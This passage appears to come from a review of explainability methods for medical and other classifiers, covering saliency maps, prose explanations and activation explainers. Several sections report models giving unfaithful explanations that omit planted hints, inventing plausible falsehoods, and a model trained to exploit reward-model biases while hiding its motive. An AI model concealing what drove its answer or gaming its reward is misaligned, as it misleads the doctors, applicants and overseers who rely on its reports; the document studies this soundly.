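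The results for the guided methods also reversed on chest X-rays. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, randomised the weights of two Inception v3 networks, one trained to detect a collapsed lung and the other to detect pneumonia. A method passed if its map from the randomised network resembled the original less than maps of two different patients resembled each other. Of eight methods, five failed on the first task and two on the second, but Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both. Chest X-rays look much alike, so this standard may be easy to meet. A hospital therefore can't rely on a method's published pass and would have to repeat the test on its own network.

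### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues also tested whether the maps highlighted the diseased area. They used public data sets of 10,675 X-rays with outlines of collapsed lungs and 14,863 X-rays with boxes around pneumonia. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, equals 1 when a map scores every pixel inside the marked region above every pixel outside it. They compared the heat maps with networks trained to locate each condition, and with a fixed picture made by averaging the marked regions of other patients.

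| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average of other patients' regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the condition | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only one heat-map method, XRAI, beat the fixed picture on either data set, even though that picture is the same for every patient. Two methods produced maps that located pneumonia better after the researchers randomised the network than before.

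XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels, was also the most repeatable. Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice and compared the two sets of maps on a scale where 1 means identical. On collapsed lungs, XRAI scored 0.643 and SmoothGrad 0.176, while networks trained to locate the condition scored 0.976. Low repeatability is not necessarily a flaw, since two networks may rely on different things, and faithful maps would then differ. XRAI, however, failed the randomisation test on both data sets. Its maps best matched the radiologists' markings but were among those least affected by what the network had learned, so in this case the most plausible maps were among the least faithful.

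CheXlocalize is a public benchmark for comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others marked the same images to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven heat-map methods compared, but its overlap with the first group's outlines was on average 24% lower than the second group's, and its hottest point fell inside those outlines 29% less often. Relative to the radiologists, it did worst on lung lesions, and it generally did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for consolidation (filled lung tissue) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue).

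The benchmark's results for pacemakers, tubes and other support devices show how hard such a score is to interpret. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the classifier would score the one with the device higher about 97% of the time, but the hottest point on the map landed on the device in only about 36% of cases. Perhaps the network used the device and Grad-CAM put the heat in the wrong place. Or perhaps the network used other signs in the image that a patient was very ill, since such patients are more likely to have devices, and the map was right. The radiologists' outlines mark only the device's location, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

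Newer evaluations address many of the same questions. *MedicalPatchNet* uses CheXlocalize to compare Grad-CAM and the related methods Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM with maps from a network that works patch by patch. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* compares maps before and after training and across different networks, using heart scans and chest X-rays with foreign objects. The overview of chest radiography reports that models locate disease more accurately when they learn diagnosis and location together and use anatomy. That fits Arun and colleagues' advice to locate abnormalities with a network trained to find them. Such a network gives the doctor a second finding to check, but it doesn't explain the first network's diagnosis.

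### Cues that nobody knew to look for

Developers also use heat maps to catch a network relying on something irrelevant. The husky experiment with LIME worked because the snow was in plain view. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set a harder test. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a cue to the images in one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if it moved more than 85% of those images to the cue's class. The normal networks used for comparison had to move fewer than 10%.

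They tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. On tagged hand X-rays, they measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The input gradient scored 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. On the dog photographs the order was reversed, with 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal ones. So an engineer who sees a highlighted tag learns very little about whether the network uses it.

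If the image has no tag, no map can point to one, so the engineer would have to notice something odd about the rest of the map. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave different maps for the two kinds of network, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. But an engineer who has been given one network has no normal version to compare it with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

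The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). Without explanations, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted cue was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about such cues, which suggests that they had some doubt about the classifier but did not reject it. The median fell to 2 only for people who had been warned and saw a different kind of explanation, one that shows how strongly the output depends on a concept named in advance, such as stripes.

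Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity scores were hard to interpret and that the maps might contain information that people fail to see. Using simple images of shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not, for each of three cues. They trained another classifier to judge whether a network relied on the cue, using only its explanations, and tested it on networks it had not seen. With heat maps, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on images without the cue, as long as they belonged to the class in which the researchers had planted it.

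This is good evidence that the maps reflect the networks' training. The result is less useful to a hospital that has a single network and doesn't know what might be wrong with it, because the classifier learned from dozens of networks that Cardozo and colleagues had deliberately spoiled with the cue it was meant to detect.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

Heat maps have nonetheless exposed real faults. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different collections, so the networks could use any difference between the collections to predict the disease. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which had a different style in each collection.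 They also highlighted arrows and other annotations that appeared in only one collection, and the edges of the image, where differences in patients' positions would show.

An accuracy figure alone could not have revealed this. Testing the network on another hospital's images helps, but *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* reports that DeGrave and colleagues argued this is not enough. A shortcut can still work on the second hospital's images if both hospitals have the same habits, such as writing notes mainly on the X-rays of their sickest patients.

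Someone still has to decide which highlights are suspicious. DeGrave and colleagues considered the outline of the heart suspicious because radiologists do not routinely use it to assess COVID-19. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found similar highlights along the heart's margins but listed them among the clinically relevant regions. The choice of method also mattered in that study, as the finer gradient maps additionally highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, any of which might be a shortcut.

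A generative model, which produces realistic images, can show what a classifier responds to as well as where it is in the image. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that DeGrave and colleagues used generative networks alongside heat maps in their COVID-19 work. They later used such a model to alter pictures of skin so that dermatologists could see what skin classifiers responded to. A heat map can only mark a mole as important, but a pair of altered pictures might show that the classifier reacts to its colour or to the redness of the surrounding skin.

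The altered picture is in effect a counterfactual explanation for images. Unlike Grad-CAM, this approach uses a second trained model, whose output reflects patterns in its training data. If dark moles in its training pictures usually had ragged edges, it may change the colour and the edge together, and the dermatologist would have to test each change separately to tell which one affected the classifier's output.

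### Many images or one patient

A heat map method doesn't need to be as reliable for finding a network's faults as for justifying a diagnosis, partly because a developer looking for faults can check hundreds of images. Suppose a method highlights the hospital tag in 65% of tagged X-rays if the network relies on the tag, and in 50% if it doesn't. A single highlighted tag is weak evidence, and should raise a 50% estimate that the network relies on the tag to only about 57%. But in 200 tagged X-rays, the developer would expect about 130 highlighted tags if the network relies on the tag and 100 if it doesn't, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

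Averaging cannot correct a biased method, as the input gradient was on the dog photographs. But once a map suggests that the network relies on the tag, a developer can test this without trusting the map. They can paste the tag onto other X-rays, or remove it, and see whether the network's output changes. If it was a false alarm, they have lost an afternoon's work. Oh and Jin defend a similar role for explanations in science. They think an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, but that the hypothesis needs support from outside the model and its explanation.

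A developer needs only enough heat maps to be informative, but a doctor with one patient needs that patient's map to be right and has no comparable way to check it. The doctor could cover the highlighted patch of the X-ray and run the network again to see whether the output depends on that patch, provided the network handles partly covered images sensibly. But this test would not show whether the network detected pneumonia there or something that often accompanies it, and the patient needs treatment for what is actually in the lung.

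The developer's advantage applies only to faults that the maps reveal. Anyone who pastes a tag onto X-rays already suspects the tag, and even people who knew about the blurred backgrounds failed to detect them. A hundred maps with all the heat inside the lungs would therefore be weak evidence that a classifier uses no shortcuts.

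## Reasons written in prose by a second model

A sentence can name what is in an image, while a heat map only shows which part mattered. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a second network to write a reason for each label that an image classifier gave to photographs of birds. The network wrote, for example, that a bird is a Kentucky warbler because it is "a yellow bird with a black cheek patch and a black crown". A birdwatcher can check that description against the photograph, but can't tell from the photograph whether the classifier used the cheek patch.

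### Justifying a label

The writing network has two inputs. One is a list of 8,192 numbers from the classifier's next-to-last layer, which describe the image. The other is the species that the classifier predicted. From these the network produces a sentence, one word at a time. It learned from photographs of 200 species, each with five descriptions written by people, and its training made this quantity as small as possible:

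*L* − λ × *E*[*p*(*C* | *s*)].

The first term, *L*, falls as the network assigns higher probability to the words people used to describe the photograph. In the second term, *s* is a sentence the network generates and *C* is the correct species. A separate text classifier receives only the sentence, and *p*(*C* | *s*) is the probability it assigns to that species. *E* is the average over the sentences the network might generate, and λ sets the weight of this reward.

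The western grebe is a water bird with a red eye. Mentioning the eye lowers the first term if people mentioned it in their descriptions, and earns a reward in the second because it helps to tell a grebe from an albatross. Neither term depends on how the bird classifier reached its label, so training would reward mentioning the red eye even if the classifier had recognised the grebe by the water around it.

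Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which explains how a model determines its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which explains how the visible evidence is compatible with that output ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justification because they thought it might be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. A justification can describe a bird accurately and help a birdwatcher without describing how the classifier identified the bird.

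In keeping with that aim, they measured how closely the sentences resembled human descriptions, and asked two experienced birdwatchers to rank the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 images. The full version had an average rank of 2.78, where 1 is best, compared with 3.11 for a version that only described the image. None of these measures tests faithfulness.

The researchers also deliberately gave the writing network the wrong species. When they labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a very colourful bird, the network's sentence mentioned colours that were not in the photograph. So if a classifier makes a mistake, a network like this may produce false evidence for it, and a doctor would receive that evidence along with the wrong diagnosis.

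In *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), Hendricks, Hu and colleagues tried to fix this with a third model, called a phrase-critic. The system writes 100 candidate sentences, splits them into phrases such as "red beak", and searches the image for each phrase. The critic then picks the fluent sentence whose phrases best match what the search found. This removes many false statements about the bird. But the critic checks sentences only against the image, so a true statement about the beak would pass even if the beak had no effect on the classifier's decision.

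### From scores to sentences

Current systems usually use an attribution tool, such as SHAP or LIME, to score each input's contribution to the classifier's decision, and a language model then turns the scores into prose. The scores give the language model some evidence about the classifier, which the bird system's training did not require its explanations to include.

The prose is easier to read. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system of this kind, reports a score of 0.793 for how well its narratives helped make sense of a prediction, compared with 0.270 for the raw SHAP output. The narratives mentioned factors that carried 94% of the total SHAP score. That is good coverage, but a narrative can mention a factor and still be wrong about whether it raised or lowered the prediction.

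Some systems also search a medical library and give the language model relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes one that predicts diabetes. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, makes the prediction, and LIME scores the patient's measurements. Using a medical reference collection, the language model, Mixtral, can put the LIME scores into plain language, answer the doctor's questions, or make its own diagnosis and give reasons for it.

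In the version that Mannocci and colleagues tested, the doctor sees the language model's reasons for its own diagnosis if that diagnosis matches the random forest's. The text therefore explains the language model's diagnosis rather than the random forest's. In their example, a patient has a glucose reading of 187. LIME gave glucose a score of 0.319, body mass index 0.114 and age 0.067. The language model listed several measurements as relevant but based its diagnosis on glucose alone. Glucose is the leading factor in both accounts, which the researchers describe as consistency, but the language model's text doesn't show how much the random forest used body mass index or age.

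The experiments, which the researchers call preliminary, measured accuracy and agreement but not faithfulness or user satisfaction. The random forest was 75% accurate and the language model 71%, and they agreed on 82% of patients, though they could agree on a diagnosis for different reasons. When the models agreed, they were usually right, but the second most common outcome was that both were wrong. In those cases the doctor would read a wrong diagnosis backed by references to the medical literature.

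Grounding an explanation in medical knowledge can even make it match the model less closely. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model to explain a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. One used a single prompt, and the other used four steps, including one that applied clinical guidelines. The four-step version scored 0.762 for its use of guidelines, compared with 0.143 for the single prompt.

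The guideline version's reasons overlapped less than the single prompt's with the three inputs that SHAP ranked highest. Overlap, measured as the number of factors on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.077 for the guideline version and 0.171 for the single prompt. Both scores are low, since a text that named three factors, one of them in SHAP's top three, would score 0.2. Low scores are unsurprising because neither version received the SHAP scores. With only 14 patients and one small language model, the gap between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

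### How well the prose repeats the scores

Even a language model that receives the scores may repeat them incorrectly. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Each prompt contained the person's data and the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation so the researchers could compare them with the prompt. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

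| Language model | Correct values | Correct directions | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Direction means whether a factor counted for or against the person. The percentages apply to single factors, so an explanation that gives three factors is more likely to contain an error. If the errors were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get all three directions right about 96% of the time, and GPT-4o mini about 36% of the time.

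In 86% of the cases where the language model got a factor's direction wrong, it presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, the German credit model counted having no checking account in the applicant's favour, which is counterintuitive, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements "plausible falsehoods". They are a kind of confabulation, meaning a specific claim in an explanation that the facts do not support.

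In the student data, a predicted 10% risk of failing was enough to assign a student to remedial classes, so for a third of the students assigned, all three leading factors pointed towards passing. Two of the language models then made up a problem, telling students who had never failed a class that their records showed "challenges in the past".

An explainer that turns a surprising score into a sensible reason can hide a fault in the model, because the score may be the first sign of that fault. For example, a lender's model might count missed payments in an applicant's favour. If a language model then listed the missed payments as a reason for refusal, it would hide the fault from the developer and give the applicant a false account of the decision.

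The errors also affected some groups more than others. In data about Saudi employees, one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Because more women than men had experience in that range, the explanations gave the right direction for the most important factor to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. There was a similar gap by age, and changing the stated age group of young employees in the prompt made almost no difference to it, so hiding such details from the language model would not have solved the problem. The two most accurate models showed no such gaps in faithfulness.

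A lender can check the text before sending it. Pratama and Tseng (2026) argue for this in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, after auditing an explanation in which a small language model reversed three of the four factors it had received. This is a single case, but the prompt had followed the usual advice to supply only a few factors and limit what the model could add. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes an automatic check. A language model extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text, and the system compares them with the SHAP table and returns any errors with instructions for correcting them.

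Such a check ensures only that the prose matches the scores. In a hypothetical case, the scores are right about the model 90% of the time and the language model reports them correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps are right in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases. Otherwise, the figure can be anywhere from 85% to 90%. A perfect check on the prose would raise it only to 90%, because the remaining errors are in the scores.

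### Deleting a cited reason

Researchers test a prose explanation against the model by changing the input and observing the output. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, 2026) distinguishes two faults in explanations. An explanation is unsound if it cites something that did not influence the answer, which researchers can test by deleting the cited factor and asking the model again. It is incomplete if it omits something that did influence the answer, which they can test by adding an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

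Most recent medical tests examine models' explanations of their own answers, which one might expect to be more faithful than a second model's. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked each model for the clinical concepts behind its answer. When they deleted these concepts from the question one at a time, only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

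In one question, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o mini cited five concepts for its answer. Deleting the facial features left the answer unchanged, but deleting the heart defect changed it. The model got credit for three of the five concepts, a score of 0.6. In the researchers' summary of the case, two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland, are conclusions rather than findings, so it isn't clear what deleting them removed.

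Explanations of correct answers scored worse than explanations of incorrect ones, averaging 0.212 compared with 0.398. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model may reach a correct answer by a shortcut and then add plausible medical reasons. Pairs of models also agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited, so a second model's agreement on an answer is little support for the first model's reasons.

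At least part of the gap between correct and incorrect answers may have a less worrying explanation. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, an electrocardiogram typical of a heart attack, and high troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A model that uses all three signs would probably still diagnose a heart attack if any one were missing, so it would score zero out of three on a removal test. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that reasoning with several sufficient routes to an answer can look decorative on such tests even if it is genuine. Easy questions often contain overlapping clues like these, and models usually get them right. In Bolla and colleagues' data, scores were indeed lower on easier questions.

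Chance could also widen the gap. A model that alternates between two answers will sometimes switch after a deletion by chance, and the test counts that switch as evidence that the deleted concept mattered. Each model tended to score lower on the questions it answered more consistently. The researchers see this as a sign of stable shortcuts, but fewer chance switches would produce the same pattern. They say that their test measures how sensitive the output is and does not reveal the model's internal mechanism.

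*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found even less sensitivity in three widely used commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 100 medical questions and quoted the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning. Blanking out one of these passages changed the answer only about 10% of the time. This test has the same difficulty with overlapping clues.

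Another of their tests avoids this difficulty because the researchers knew what had changed the models' answers. They added a hint to each question that named one option as correct. When the hint named a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

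Correct hints raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 92% to 100% and Gemini's from 89% to 99%. The hints must have supplied some of those answers, but the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned them. A doctor could face a similar problem if a referral letter names a suspected diagnosis. A model might adopt that diagnosis and cite the patient's symptoms as its reasons, and the doctor would mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

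### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests with planted hints become less informative as newer models stop being misled by the hints. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, as it should if it reveals how the model makes decisions.

They used seven data sets, covering heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer as well as income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. A language model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. An observer, which is another language model, then sees a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and predicts what the first model will say. The observer makes one prediction with the explanation and one without it. If *A* is its accuracy without the explanation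 and *B* its accuracy with it, the score is

(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with scores ranging from 11% to 36.5%.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's behavior on related questions. The explanations also made people more confident. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers wrote those questions, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

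Any sensible explanation might improve prediction, so a gain need not mean that a model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. For Gemma 3, it was 35.0% and 33.2%.

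The difference is too consistent to dismiss as chance, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though those models had no access to the computation they were supposed to explain. Most of the gain could therefore come from a reasonable account of how such a question is usually answered.

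This may not carry over to the diabetes system, even though that system also shows reasons from a second model that reached the same answer. Large language models are trained on much the same kinds of text and may give similar answers about a heart patient. A random forest trained only on patient records could behave quite differently from Mixtral on the next patient, and Mannocci and colleagues did not test whether Mixtral's reasons help to predict the forest's behavior.

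Some explanations failed badly despite the average gain. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers then made a wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. The explanation it generated was that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

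An explanation can pass the prediction test even if most of its reasons fail the removal tests. A text that names one factor that affects the model's output and three that don't may still help an observer predict that output. But a doctor who reads the text cannot tell which of the four factors has an effect.

When the classifier is a separate model, though, the doctor's software can test the explanation with little computation. The explanation for the diabetes patient cites only glucose. The software could replace the reading of 187 with a normal one, keep everything else the same, and run the random forest again. If the forest no longer predicts diabetes, the claim that glucose was important has direct support. If it still predicts diabetes, glucose alone cannot account for the prediction, even if the medical literature strongly supports the explanation.

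## Language models that describe another model's activations

Deleting a cited factor and rerunning a model shows whether the output depends on that factor, but not how the model used it. LIME, SHAP and surrogate models have the same limitation because they also use only inputs and outputs. Some researchers therefore examine the model's internals.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer computes an activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers that later layers use in their own computations. If a model takes its diagnosis from a referral letter but cites only symptoms, its activations may still contain evidence of the letter's influence. Nobody can read that evidence directly, so researchers train a second language model to describe activations in sentences.

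An activation can hold information that the model doesn't use for its answer, such as a patient's sex in a question about a broken wrist. Even a perfect description of the activation would therefore show only what was available to the later layers. Finding out which information they used requires a further test.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers to answer plain-English questions about activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model that it will explain. A program runs some text through the target and records activations from one layer. It then gives the oracle a question, preceded by one placeholder token for each recorded activation. Early in the oracle's own computation, the program adds the recorded activation *v* to the oracle's activation *h* at the placeholder:

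*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖.

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The added vector has the direction of *v* and the length of *h*, so activations of very different sizes are all added at the same strength.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. In some, the target had instructions to adopt a personality, such as a pirate's, and the oracles answered a question about the target's tone. In others, they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, they predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after those whose activations were recorded.

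The researchers then tested the oracles on information that did not appear in the text. They used 20 versions of the language model Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This was a real success, but the oracle was still wrong in most cases and had not been trained to express doubt.

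The training method is also limited because it needs questions with known answers. Researchers can write a question and answer about a model talking like a pirate because they told it to talk that way. But nobody can label an activation with the true reason for a diagnosis, so an oracle has to generalise from easy questions to the ones that matter.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

An oracle can also answer correctly without using any information about how the target model works. It might recover the input text from the activations and then answer from that text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

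*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether explainers reveal privileged information, meaning facts about a model that someone can get from its internal states but not by prompting it. On a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses, a trained explainer with Llama 3.1's activations got 64% right, as did Llama itself given only the text. With another model, Ministral, the text alone did better, by 68% to 61%. Good results on these questions are therefore weak evidence that an explainer can read a model's internal states.

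For a stricter test, they trained a target model on facts about invented people, such as each person's favourite food. The explainer identified the person's country 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts, and never when the foods and countries were invented. In a second test, they trained the explainer, but not the target, on the facts. A faithful explainer should have found nothing in the target, but this one gave the answers it had been trained on 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of those could be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the higher scores show that the explainer was drawing on its own training rather than the target's activations.

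A medical explainer could easily make the same mistake. Its training data would link pneumonia with fever and cough, so its explanation might mention those symptoms even if the target model hadn't used them.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues replied by testing their more broadly trained oracles on their own version of the shuffled test. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14% for the open models, and it reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Most answers were still wrong, but together with the secret-word results, this is good evidence that some information comes from the target.

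An explainer model may do better if it starts as a copy of the target, the model it explains. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models learned to explain their own internal computations more accurately than other models did, and that explainers did better the more they resembled the target. This advantage seems to shrink or vanish when the task is to predict behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations had an advantage of only a few percentage points. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers and each other's, and found no advantage in self-prediction. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models guessed the setting that controls their own randomness no better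 than they guessed other models' settings.

Many of the models that hospitals and lenders use are not language models. A copy of a random forest can't be trained to write, so its explainer would have to be a different kind of model. Training one model to explain another is hard even when both are language models. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to explain Llama's activations, it scored zero on the currency questions, compared with 79% for an explainer built from Llama, and it scored no more than 20% on any of the six kinds of question.

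### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and is trained to rebuild it from the compressed form. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used ordinary text as the compressed form of an activation. This approach doesn't need questions with known answers, because the rebuilt activation can be compared with the original. The method has four steps.

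1. Run a large body of text through the target and record activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through, scaling each to a length of 1.
2. Make two copies of the target. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description. The reconstructor takes the description and produces an activation.
3. Give both a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a model would need to notice to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write that summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
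4. Train the two together. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and earns more reward for those that the reconstructor can turn back into something close to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training tries to minimise

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

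1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the descriptions bring it down to 0.15, the score is 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished explainers 0.6 to 0.8.

*L* can be low even if the sentences are false. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "kidney failure" for every activation from a text about asthma. The reconstructor could learn to turn "kidney failure" back into an asthma activation, and the loss would be as low as with the right word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general objection that a good reconstruction proves the text holds enough information to recreate the activation, but doesn't prove that what the text says about it is true.

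Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the loss does not require readable text. They rely on the warm start, and on a penalty for drifting away from it, to keep the descriptions intelligible. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction score went up. The finished explainers don't seem to use a secret code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. These tests don't show that the descriptions are true, because a false description would also keep its meaning when paraphrased or translated.

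### What Anthropic found with them

Anthropic used these explainers when it audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

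In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this account.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the content of a description affects what the model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results, Δ, to the model's activation:

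*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Adding "mouse" to an activation might make the word "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but included a rule that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't mention a number. This is the best evidence that a description can capture something the model uses. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public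 service.

In the largest test, an auditing game, an AI auditor had to find the motive behind a target model's odd habits. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the new explainers succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The explainer started as a copy of the target, so it had the motive in its own weights. That is legitimate in an audit, but the result does not show that an independent explainer could have found the motive.

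Karvonen, Ong and colleagues doubt that the case studies needed the explainers. They described four of the published behaviours, including the Russian reply and the rigged calculator, to two older Claude models without revealing the causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Three guesses still have to be narrowed down, and the explainers' descriptions may have helped Anthropic's researchers decide where to look first. But the researchers confirmed the cause by searching the training data.

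### How often the descriptions are false

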